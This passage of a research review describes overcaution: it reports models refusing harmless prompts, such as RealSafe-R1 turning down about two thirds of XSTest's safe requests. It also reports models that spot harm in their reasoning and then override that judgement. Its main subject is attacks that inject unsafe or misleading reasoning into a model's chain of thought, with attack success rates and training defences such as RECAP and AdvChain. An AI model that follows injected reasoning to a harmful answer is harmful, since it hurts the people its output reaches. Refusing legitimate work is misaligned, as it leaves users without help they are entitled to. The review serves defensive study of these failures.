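Some of the training carried over. DAPO raised the 14-billion-parameter student's score by 30.4 points on ordinary prompts and by 31.3 points under injection. But it eliminated 97% of the harmful answers in the ordinary test and only 62% under injection. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would think the problem nearly solved. STAR-1 eliminated 45% of the harmful answers in the ordinary test and 20% under injection.

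DAPO also beat fine-tuning on the same prompts by more than 21 points under injection, for both models. This counts against the strong claim that outcome rewards leave a model unable to recover, but a weaker version still fits the results. During training, the score under injection rose slowly and then levelled off, as it would if the model soon stopped producing unsafe openings to practise on. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored similarly after DAPO, with 95.60% on ordinary prompts and 80.21% under injection. With RECAP, Peng and colleagues' own method, which makes the model practise recovery, the 14-billion-parameter student lost less than one point under injection.

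These tests injected only the opening of the trace. When Peng and colleagues replaced the whole trace, so that a model could recover only in its final answer, the two DAPO-trained students scored 70.29% and 73.48%.

The STAR-1 row may understate how well training on that dataset can work. *Self-ReSET* reports an ordinary StrongREJECT score of 99.8% for the 8-billion-parameter student after STAR-1, compared with 77.00% here, so Peng and colleagues may have trained a weaker version. Even the stronger version responded safely only 0.5% of the time under HCoT, the misleading-reasoning attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues used to test SInternal. A DAPO-trained student that had scored 99.3% on StrongREJECT responded safely 1.0% of the time. As in the SInternal test, the misleading reasoning may not have been in the trace itself.

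### Swapping traces between models

Peng and colleagues also tested how much one model's reasoning steers another when neither has had extra safety training. They gave each model the first 200 words of a reasoning trace by either the 1.5-billion-parameter student or the 32-billion-parameter one, the safest student. The table shows safety scores on StrongREJECT. Scores for the untrained 14-billion-parameter student differ slightly from those above, which are averages of three runs.

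| Model | No injected text | Opening by the 1.5B student | Opening by the 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 | 51.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 | 63.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 | 71.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 | 69.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 | 74.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 | 84.35 |

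The smallest and largest students scored about the same when they continued from their own openings as when they started from scratch. This comparison serves as a check on the method, and it shows that injecting text had little effect by itself.

Most of the 91.7% average rise mentioned earlier comes from the smallest student. The other three had an average relative rise of 34%, and the 14-billion-parameter student gained less than two points. The relative falls averaged 36.4% and varied less, from 22% to 51%. The 32-billion-parameter student had the largest fall and ended up less safe than two smaller ones.

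A rough calculation makes it easier to compare models that start from different scores. Suppose that with probability f a model follows the injected text to the outcome its author would have reached, and otherwise answers as it normally would. If s is the model's ordinary score, a the author's and u the score under injection, then

u = f × a + (1 − f) × s, so f = (s − u) / (s − a).

A model that ignores the injected text has f = 0, and one that always follows it has f = 1. When the smallest student writes the openings, f is 0.69 for the 7-billion-parameter student, 0.29 for the 8-billion, 0.64 for the 32-billion and 0.23 for Qwen3-4B.

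By the same calculation, the 14-billion-parameter student has an f of 0.36 before safety training, 0.34 after STAR-1 and 0.22 after DAPO. STAR-1 made the student safer when it wrote its own reasoning but hardly changed how readily it followed someone else's, while DAPO changed both.

Qwen3-4B's result is harder to explain because the model became less safe even with openings written by the 32-billion-parameter student. That student is safer than its siblings but less safe than Qwen3-4B, and about 28% of its own answers were harmful, so some loss would be expected from unsafe content alone. But Qwen3-4B lost 11 points, and it would have lost only about 5 with an f of 0.23, the value for the smallest student's text. Qwen3-4B comes from a different model family, so unfamiliar writing may have caused some of the loss. The larger student may also write more persuasive reasoning.

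A second experiment supports the idea that Qwen3-4B took on the other model's attitude. When Qwen3-4B continued from the same student's openings, its helpfulness on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 84.0% to 93.2%. When the 32-billion-parameter student continued from Qwen3-4B's openings, its helpfulness fell from 97.2% to 88.0%. If unfamiliar text merely confused the models, Qwen3-4B would probably not have become more willing to help with both harmless and harmful requests. A cleaner test would use openings from a different model at least as safe as Qwen3-4B.

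### Reasoning that drifts by itself

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same weakness in unaltered reasoning. They collected reasoning traces from the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with and without STAR-1 training, on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. GPT-4o scored each step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers kept the traces whose first steps scored 2 or less and whose final answers Llama-Guard classified as harmful. They then rescaled the traces to a common length and averaged the scores at each point.

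The average often began below 1.5 and passed 4.0 in the last steps. When the models wrongly refused harmless prompts, their reasoning began above 4.5 on a 5-point scale of helpfulness and often fell below 2.0 in the second half. Zhu and colleagues call this a snowball effect, in which a small deviation grows because the model has never learned to correct it.

The evidence for gradual growth is weak. Because the researchers selected traces that began safe and ended in a harmful answer, the average score was almost bound to rise. Averaging could also explain the smooth slope, since the average would climb steadily even if each trace jumped straight from 1 to 5 at a different point. The analysis does show that traces can begin safe and end in a harmful answer even after STAR-1 training, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. Some of these traces may also have been heading for a harmful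 answer while their text still looked safe, since *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that the outcome rarely changes after about the first fifth of a trace.

### A test with 150 altered traces

To test recovery directly, Zhu and colleagues started with 150 harmful requests that the untrained 7-billion-parameter student had refused. A teacher model rewrote each of the student's safe traces so that it turned towards compliance partway through. Each tested model then continued from the altered text. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

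| Training data | DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.67 | 30.00 |
| UnsafeChain | 60.67 | 39.33 |
| STAR-1 | 54.67 | 12.67 |
| SafeChain | 44.00 | 14.00 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.67 | not tested |

The untrained student gave harmful answers to 112 requests that it had refused when it wrote its own reasoning. Training on the public datasets helped, but three of the four trained versions still gave harmful answers to between 66 and 91 of the 150 requests.

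STAR-1's large lead over SafeChain also disappeared. On ordinary StrongREJECT prompts in the same study, attacks succeeded 6% of the time after STAR-1 training and 38% after SafeChain training. On the altered traces, STAR-1 did worse than SafeChain by 16 prompts out of 150. Each rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is uncertain which of the two does better on these traces.

The training traces may explain this. Zhu and colleagues scored STAR-1's examples step by step and found that the reasoning stayed safe throughout. A model trained on such traces can imitate them by learning how a refusal starts, but when it is given an altered trace, it doesn't write the start itself.

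RealSafe-R1 doesn't fit this explanation. Its training examples all end in refusals and none teaches recovery, yet it gave harmful answers to only 22 of the 150 requests. Training a model to imitate safe reasoning can therefore make it resistant to altered traces, at least when the training set is large and consists entirely of refusals. The drawback is that RealSafe-R1 also refused about two thirds of XSTest's harmless prompts. The 150-request test doesn't measure over-refusal because it contains only harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues' own method, AdvChain, trains on reasoning that goes wrong and is then corrected. It let 9.33% of the attacks succeed, with much less over-refusal.

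Qwen3-4B was much less vulnerable before safety training, although the altered reasoning came from another family of models. STAR-1 and SafeChain both cut its failures by more than half, but UnsafeChain increased them from 45 to 59. The damage from altered reasoning evidently depends on both the model's earlier training and the safety data, so results from DeepSeek-R1's weakly aligned students may exaggerate the problem for other models. Another limitation is that one teacher model wrote all the alterations. The test is also built much like AdvChain's training data, which could inflate AdvChain's results but shouldn't affect how the public datasets compare with each other.

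### Noticing a bad thought without leaving it

A model might follow bad reasoning because it can't tell that anything is wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested this on ordinary problems in mathematics, science and programming. They used five students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and four kinds of unhelpful thought:

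- rambling with no information about the problem
- reasoning about an entirely different question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that contains mistakes and reaches a wrong answer.

In one experiment, the models read a question and a thought, and classified the thought as helpful or unhelpful. In the other, the researchers placed the same kind of thought at the start of a model's reasoning trace, and the model then had to solve the question. They left the trace open so that the model could still change its approach.

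Most models classified every kind of thought well except attempts with mistakes, and larger models did better. But every kind lowered accuracy when it appeared in the reasoning trace, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the large models almost always classified them correctly.

Yang and colleagues read 30 failures by the 70-billion-parameter model after it received short irrelevant thoughts. In 28 of them, the model carried on in the style of the injected text and never returned to the user's question. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but only to check a detail within the irrelevant reasoning. Words such as "wait" are therefore poor evidence of recovery, since a model can check its arithmetic while solving the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successes, the model recognised the mistake in the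 trace, and in 9 it reasoned afresh in the final response. The other 5 were lucky guesses.

Reminders helped only a little. Adding an instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the injected thought with a sentence telling the model to think again raised accuracy by 15–34 points for mistaken attempts and full-length thoughts about an altered question, and by 2–13 points for the other kinds of injected thought. Accuracy for the first two kinds still reached at most about half its normal level.

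Larger models sometimes did worse. When the irrelevant thought was only a tenth of its full length, the smallest student of DeepSeek-R1 was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. Model size mattered less with longer thoughts and made little difference at full length. The largest student also lost the most safety in the trace-swapping experiment, although the injected text there was about the user's request.

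Yang and colleagues then tried a harmful version of the test. The user asked a harmless question, and the injected thought switched to one of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. In all three families, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers. When the harmful request was in the user's message, larger models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were safer than smaller ones. So a developer who tested only harmful user messages would rank these models in the wrong order for attacks on the reasoning trace.

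The gap between noticing and recovering is real, but the two experiments also differ in difficulty. In the classification test, the instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for, such as a thought that addressed a different question, while in the recovery test the model had to decide to look for faults on its own. The models may therefore be able to judge a faulty thought but fail to check for one. That would match Yong and Bach's finding that models complied with requests they could correctly label as unsafe. Yang and colleagues could not run the injection tests on leading commercial models such as o1, because users have no access to their reasoning traces.

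### Why recovery looks better in mathematics

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at one of five points and changed it in one of seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step by another model. Others inserted random characters, an encyclopedia paragraph, a false fact or the opening of an unrelated line of reasoning. The model then continued each altered trace eight times.

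In most conditions, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps with some of the models' own reasoning between them.

In this study, the model that continued the reasoning also mattered far more than the one that began it. When QwQ-32B, a strong model from Alibaba, took over altered traces by the 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, it recovered on 97.1% of problems. When the small student took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67.1%, only slightly more than the 65.3% with its own traces. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found that an unsafe opening by the small student halved the safety score of a model 20 times its size.

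Part of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and left the model's earlier correct reasoning in place, so the model had something to return to. They criticise Yang and colleagues' setup as unrealistic because the injected thoughts replace the start of the trace and use none of the model's own reasoning. This criticism is fair for ordinary mistakes, which arise in the middle of a model's own work, but it applies less to safety, because an adversary who controls the trace can leave no sound reasoning in it.

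*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) uses a design between these two. Li and Goyal interrupted a model's correct reasoning with a passage making up a fifth of the same model's reasoning trace on another problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 of their models could normally solve, average accuracy fell from 100% to 74.9%, and on programming problems it fell to 59.1%. Benchmark scores did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

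Since each model had written its own distracting passage, an unfamiliar style can't explain these failures. Two of Li and Goyal's results bear on safety training, although they did not test safety. Student models inherited a teacher's poor recovery even when they trained only on its correct traces, and reinforcement learning improved recovery after fine-tuning had stopped helping. The second result is consistent with DAPO outperforming fine-tuning under unsafe injection.

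The style of a reasoning trace can also affect how much doubt a model goes on to express. In von Recum and colleagues' study, the most consistently harmful change was a paraphrase that kept the trace's meaning. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. The paraphrase removed much of that doubt, and the models continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt in under 8% of later sentences. They also stopped sooner and made more mistakes. After most other changes, doubt rose sharply for a few sentences. Unsafe reasoning written in a confident tone might suppress doubt in the same way, though nobody in these studies tested that on harmful requests.

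In Peng and colleagues' own mathematics test, on the MATH-500 benchmark, openings by the 1.5-billion-parameter student lowered the accuracy of the four larger students by only 1.0 to 7.0 points. These small drops are weak evidence of good recovery, because the 1.5-billion-parameter student solves 77.8% of the problems and most of its openings were probably sound. By the earlier calculation, f is 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter student, close to its 0.64 on harmful prompts.

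There may also be a more basic reason why recovery is harder in safety than in mathematics. A wrong step in mathematics conflicts with the problem or with other steps, and the model can notice the conflict. Unsafe reasoning can be accurate, coherent and relevant to the user's request, so that the only thing wrong is that the model shouldn't be helping, and the text may contain no contradiction for it to notice.

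### Detecting altered text and resisting it

A model might recover more often if it knew that someone else had written part of its output. Text inserted this way for the model to continue is usually called a "prefill". *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026) measured whether models can recognize prefills and whether recognizing them is associated with resisting them.

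The researchers wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as a choice between independent and big-budget video games. They avoided harmful topics because a model that rejects an inserted plan to commit fraud may be reacting to the fraud, without detecting that the plan was inserted. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it gave the same answer to seven rewordings. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

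They then altered the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier turn in the conversation, usually to argue for the option the model didn't prefer. They counted the model as resisting if its final choice went against the inserted text. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier output had come from someone else, without letting it reason before replying.

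Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, detected 9–35% of the insertions that went against its preferences and never flagged unaltered text. When its reasoning was altered, it returned to its own preference 48.6% of the time. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (0.08) across all the models and all kinds and directions of alteration, so models that were good at spotting inserted text were not noticeably better at resisting it.

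The correlation compares average rates, so it doesn't rule out a link within a single model. When its reasoning was altered, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 25% of trials and detected it without resisting in 11%. With the overall rates, these figures imply that it resisted about two thirds of the insertions it detected and under two fifths of those it missed, so detection and resistance were linked in that case. When the opening of its answer was altered, it detected the insertion but complied anyway in 28% of trials.

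Detection and resistance also depend on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on resistance. When the inserted reasoning argued against a model's preference, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high, depending on the model. A model may thus return to its usual answer because its preference is strong, without detecting the interference.

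How often models detect inserted text depends heavily on how researchers ask. With the strongest prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of altered reasoning. Models warned in advance detected and resisted insertions more often, but the warning also led them to disown text they had written. In a separate test with replaced conversation turns, models that were only asked to continue almost never mentioned the change. A defence that relies on detection would therefore have to prompt for it and accept some false alarms.

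It is unclear how much of this applies to refusals. Developers train refusals deliberately, unlike a trivial preference between kinds of video game, and harmful text may itself alert a model. For closed models that don't accept inserted reasoning, Wang and colleagues had to put it between reasoning markers in the visible reply, where it may not work like a real trace. But if refusals behave like these preferences, a strong tendency to refuse would protect a model even when it doesn't recognise the injected text as foreign. The tendency would also apply to harmless requests, and RealSafe-R1's results appear to show both effects.

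## The case for training models to recover from bad reasoning

Models that learn only from flawless reasoning get no practice at correcting themselves, so Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should include mistakes and their corrections in the training data.

One reason to take the argument seriously is that many unsafe traces start well. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, studied responses to 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model identified the harm in its trace but overrode that judgement in a later step. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. They classified the overrides in five models, and in all five the most common kind, at over 55%, was deciding that adding a warning to the answer would be enough. The models in Yong and Bach's study also spotted harm but did not act on it.

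### Imitating corrections

AdvChain, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, teaches recovery by imitation. To make a "temptation-correction" example, they start with a harmful prompt and a safe reasoning trace with steps c₁ to cₙ. A teacher model picks a point k and inserts a passage in which the reasoning starts to justify the request and work out how to answer it. It then inserts a correction that names the danger and rejects the justification. The new trace is

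(c₁, …, cₖ, drift, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ),

and the final answer is still a refusal.

A "hesitation-correction" example does the reverse. The prompt is harmless, but the inserted passage wrongly labels it harmful and concludes that the model should refuse. The correction then identifies the mistake and returns to helping.

The training set has 800 examples of the first kind and 200 of the second. The harmful prompts and their original traces come from STAR-1, and the harmless prompts come from a set of 915 that Wang and colleagues made to go with it. The table shows the results for two models as percentages. Lower is better in the first five rows and higher in the last three.

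| Test | DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | + AdvChain | Qwen3-4B | + AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, altered traces | 74.67 | 9.33 | 30.00 | 8.67 |
| Attack success, StrongREJECT | 45.05 | 2.00 | 9.50 | 1.00 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 26.00 | 9.00 | 24.80 | 10.68 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 16.80 | 18.00 | 10.80 | 12.50 |
| Over-refusal, WildJailbreak | 10.40 | 12.67 | 16.00 | 18.00 |
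| MATH-500 | 92.80 | 93.40 | 97.00 | 96.20 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.30 | 49.33 | 71.35 | 69.50 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.60 | 36.50 | 53.03 | 52.40 |

STAR-1 is a good comparison for AdvChain because AdvChain's harmful prompts and most of its text come from STAR-1. The 7-billion-parameter student gave 82 harmful answers on the 150 altered traces after training on STAR-1, and 14 after training on AdvChain. The inserted drifts and corrections probably account for most of that difference, although the test traces resemble AdvChain's training data.

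The lower over-refusal is harder to attribute to the corrections. AdvChain's student refused 18.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and STAR-1's refused 42.0%, but AdvChain's training included 200 harmless prompts with helpful answers and STAR-1's included none. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary harmless examples also reduce over-refusal. When Zhu and colleagues varied the mix within a fixed total of 1,000 examples, more temptation examples lowered attack success and more hesitation examples lowered over-refusal. Replacing harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones might have lowered over-refusal too, so a control with 200 harmless traces without corrections would have been useful.

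AdvChain gave 14 harmful answers on the altered traces, compared with 22 for RealSafe-R1. That difference is too small to show that training on corrections works better than training on a large set of plain refusals, though AdvChain causes far less over-refusal.

### Should the model learn to write the mistake?

AdvChain's loss covers the whole trace and the answer. If "before" and "after" stand for the original steps on either side of the insertion, the loss for a harmful prompt x with answer a is

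When a model is trained on a prompt x, reasoning that drifts and is then corrected, and a final answer a, the loss is the sum of four terms: −log P(before | x) − log P(drift | x, before) − log P(correction | x, before, drift) − log P(after, a | x, before, drift, correction). Minimizing the third term trains the model to correct its reasoning after it has drifted, but minimizing the second also trains it to produce the drift.

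The third term teaches the model to recover, but the second trains it to write the harmful drift. All 800 harmful examples contain this drift, so a model that imitated them perfectly would start to go wrong on every harmful request and then correct itself.

Training a model to recover can make its answers safer even if the model drifts into unsafe reasoning more often. If a model drifts with probability t and recovers with probability c, it gives a harmful answer with probability t(1 − c). A model that drifts in 10% of its traces and never recovers gives harmful answers 10% of the time. One that drifts in every trace but recovers 98% of the time gives harmful answers 2% of the time, though all its traces contain unsafe reasoning. Zhu and colleagues judged only the final answers, so their scores don't measure how often models trained with AdvChain write unsafe reasoning. This matters for open-weight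 models because their users can read the traces.

Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the mistake in the text but leaving it out of the loss, which becomes

−log P(correction, a | x, flawed reasoning).

*STAR-S* (2026) includes flawed openings in its training data but doesn't train the model to produce them, so that it doesn't learn flawed reasoning. Safety Backtrack, a method from Mao and colleagues, does the same. It keeps the model's own flawed trace, has the model write a check of the part that went wrong, and trains the model only on the check and the answer.

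A second method, Safety Recomposition, rewrites the flawed part so that the model never trains on a trace containing the mistake. Comparing the two methods tests whether training on mistakes helps. On five safety tests where lower scores are better, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 41.7 to 11.5 with either method. Qwen3-32B's fell from 39.8 to 9.9 with the mistakes left in and to 6.1 with the mistakes rewritten.

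So on direct requests and jailbreaks, keeping the mistakes did not help, and it made the largest model somewhat worse. This is evidence against the broad claim that models need to see errors to become safe. Testing the narrower claim, that they need such practice to recover when someone else has started the reasoning, requires starting them from bad reasoning.

### Rewarding recovery

Peng and colleagues ran that test with RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling), a reinforcement learning method. For half of the safety-related training prompts, the model has to continue a trace that starts with about 500 words of bad reasoning it didn't write. Its reward depends only on the final answer.

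The bad reasoning is unsafe for harmful prompts and overcautious for harmless ones. For harmful prompts, Peng and colleagues used a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled five of its traces for each prompt and kept one that Llama-Guard classified as unsafe, or, if there were none, the one it rated least likely to be safe. For harmless prompts, they fine-tuned the same model on STAR-1's harmful examples until it refused too readily, then took the openings of its overcautious traces. In both cases, a model that continues in the direction of the injected text gets a low reward.

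Suppose the model writes eight continuations of an unsafe opening and two of them recover. With a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each recovery has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training therefore makes the two recoveries considerably more likely. If all eight are safe, the model again learns nothing from them. RECAP applies the same principle, but it samples 16 outputs per prompt, and its safety reward is a continuous score from a classifier, IBM's Granite Guardian.

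Starting from bad reasoning also produces more groups of outputs that the model can learn from. If the 8-billion-parameter student's safety scores after DAPO applied equally to every prompt, a group of 16 outputs would contain at least one unsafe answer 40% of the time in ordinary training and 98% of the time with injected reasoning. The model would therefore keep learning from prompts that ordinary training had nearly exhausted.

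The objective skips the injected tokens. In the notation used earlier for GRPO, training maximises

(1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) × Aᵢ ),

where i runs over the outputs in a group and t over the tokens that the model wrote itself. N is the total number of those tokens, ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for one token and Aᵢ is the advantage of the whole output. For an ordinary prompt, t starts at the first token of the trace, and for an injected one it starts just after the inserted text.

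The model didn't choose the injected words, and its reward reflects what it wrote after them. RECAP leaves them out, so unlike AdvChain, it doesn't train the model to write the mistake. Including them might not have taught the model much, because every output in the group shares the same opening and the advantages add up to zero, so the upward and downward pushes on those tokens would largely cancel. But they would still have counted towards N and made each update smaller. In testing, the trained 14-billion-parameter student writes an average of 481 tokens after an unsafe opening, so a 500-word injection would take up more than half the text.

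Skipping the injected tokens also means the reward reinforces only the recovery, whereas an ordinary outcome reward would reinforce the bad opening too.

### What RECAP achieved

Peng and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the mix of 5,000 harmful, harmless and mathematics prompts described earlier, injecting nothing into the mathematics problems. The table compares RECAP with DAPO on the same prompts. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. The safety rows give safety scores, or the equivalent for FORTRESS. The over-refusal rows give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered helpfully, and the last three rows give accuracy.

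| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, untrained | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Safety, StrongREJECT with injected reasoning | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Safety, WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Safety, FORTRESS | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
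| Over-refusal, XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Over-refusal, FORTRESS | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
| MATH-500 | 81.00 | 82.20 | 83.60 | 86.40 | 88.80 | 90.00 |
| GSM8K | 90.32 | 93.71 | 93.72 | 95.20 | 97.19 | 97.77 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.00 | 66.67 | 70.00 | 86.67 | 86.67 | 86.67 |

RECAP cut the number of harmful answers under injected reasoning from 65 to 4 out of 313 for the smaller student, and from 61 to 6 for the larger one. The larger student's tendency to follow someone else's reasoning to its conclusion, roughly measured by f, was 0.22 after DAPO and 0.01 after RECAP.

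This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for finding out why outcome rewards leave a gap. The two versions of the 14-billion-parameter student were trained with the same prompts and rewards and scored the same on ordinary StrongREJECT prompts, but only one had practised on bad openings. The large difference between them when bad reasoning was injected is good evidence that lack of practice causes most of the failures that remain after DAPO. If these models inherently followed any preceding text, practice shouldn't have helped so much.

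The training and test openings were similar, though, because both came from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To check whether this mattered, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with openings from a small Llama model. It scored 99.68% on the same injection test, the same score as with openings from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 80.21% after DAPO.

RECAP's safety gains over DAPO don't seem to be an artifact of using GPT-4o as the judge. On 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, three human annotators put safety at 82.0% after DAPO and 92.8% after RECAP, close to GPT-4o's scores of 82.4% and 93.6%.

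RECAP also improved safety on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, where nobody had altered the model's reasoning. A jailbreak can lead a model into unsafe reasoning without any injected text, so practice at recovering should help there too. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of its traces, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. When unsafe reasoning was injected, 68.9% of the model's first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the text it wrote. This suggests that it hadn't only learned to react to the end of an injected passage, since it would then have reconsidered immediately. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the traces are so short that a quarter is only about 50 tokens, and because Yang and colleagues found that a model can stop to reconsider and still continue with the wrong reasoning.

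The improvement in over-refusal looks less secure. After DAPO, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 78.00% on XSTest in the main comparison, but 89.20% when the safety reward was a simple yes or no, and 90.40% and 92.00% in two runs without the mathematics problems. RECAP's 91.87% is at most a few points better than those last three scores. There is also little sign that the overcautious openings made a difference. Models that practised only on unsafe openings scored about as well on XSTest, and Peng and colleagues didn't test the overcautious ones separately.

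RECAP does not harm performance in mathematics. Over three training runs, the smaller student averaged 72.22% on AIME after RECAP, compared with 71.11% before training and 64.45% after DAPO. The difference between RECAP and DAPO is between two and three problems. Peng and colleagues don't claim that learning to recover from unsafe reasoning made the student better at mathematics.

RECAP also worked with other forms of reinforcement learning. With the yes-or-no reward, the smaller student scored 96.49% under injection, compared with 84.66% for DAPO with the same reward. With GRPO in place of DAPO, RECAP reached 98.72%. Backtracking did much worse, with the same student scoring 67.51% under injection and 75.00% on XSTest. This older method uses fine-tuning and preference tuning to teach a model to write a special marker and start its response again.

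RECAP rewards only the answer, so the reasoning could remain less safe than the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this with SARA, a method that also rewards the reasoning. When neither method trained on flawed openings, SARA's traces showed awareness of the danger more often than RECAP's under injected reasoning, by 11.1 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 22.7 for a 14-billion-parameter model. SARA's reasoning and answers also agreed more often, but its answers were less safe than RECAP's. Adding flawed openings to the training made the models more robust to injected reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning and training on flawed openings therefore seem to help in different ways, and a developer might want to do both.

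### How much bad reasoning, and what kind?

Peng and colleagues varied three features of the injected text for the 8-billion-parameter student. In these runs, they left out the mathematics problems and injected reasoning only into harmful prompts. The last three rows use harmful prompts from STAR-1 instead, so they have their own baseline. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Training | StrongREJECT, injected | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest, helpful | FORTRESS, helpful |
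|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection (DAPO) | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |
| 100 words | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 | 94.80 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 | 91.60 |
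| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 | 91.72 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 | 87.20 |
| STAR-1 prompts, unsafe openings | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 | 91.00 |
| STAR-1 prompts, no openings | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 | 92.29 |
| STAR-1 prompts, safe openings | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 | 93.00 |

Peng and colleagues chose a share of 50% as the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but 75% was safer. It raised the WildJailbreak score by 6.5 points and the FORTRESS score by 4.8, and lowered helpfulness by 0.8 and 3.7 points. A developer who worries more about jailbreaks than about unnecessary refusals could reasonably prefer 75%. At 100%, the scores on both jailbreak tests fell again, probably because the model no longer practised starting a safe trace on its own.

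Passages of 500 words gave the best results under injection and on WildJailbreak. With 700 words, the model did better on FORTRESS, but its helpfulness dropped by more than four points on both tests. Even 100 words improved safety under injection by 5.4 points over DAPO, so short passages are enough for a model to learn something about recovery.

The source of the openings mattered most. When training started from safe reasoning, the model ended up far less safe than with no injected text, scoring 71.88% on ordinary StrongREJECT prompts compared with 97.44%. This is expected from how advantages are calculated, because most groups that start from sound reasoning are uniformly safe. Training also doesn't reward the model for the good opening, which it didn't write. Safe openings can be poor training material even though, as the trace-swapping experiment showed, they can help a model when it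 answers.

This result also shows that the injected text has to steer the model toward the wrong response. That rules out the simplest alternative explanation for RECAP's success, that training on any injected text makes a model more robust.

### Practising on the model's own mistakes

In both AdvChain and RECAP, the mistakes come from another model and stay fixed throughout training. *Self-ReSET* argues that fixed errors cover only a small part of what can go wrong, and that they look less and less like the model's own errors as training changes the model. Its alternative is to collect mistakes from the model while it trains:

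1. The model reasons about harmful and harmless prompts in ordinary reinforcement learning, and a guard model labels each token of the trace as safe or unsafe so far.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, the trace counts as an error. The algorithm cuts it at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt with that opening.
3. Later training starts from the stored openings, with a reward of 1 for a safe or properly helpful answer and 0 otherwise. When none are left, training goes back to ordinary prompts.
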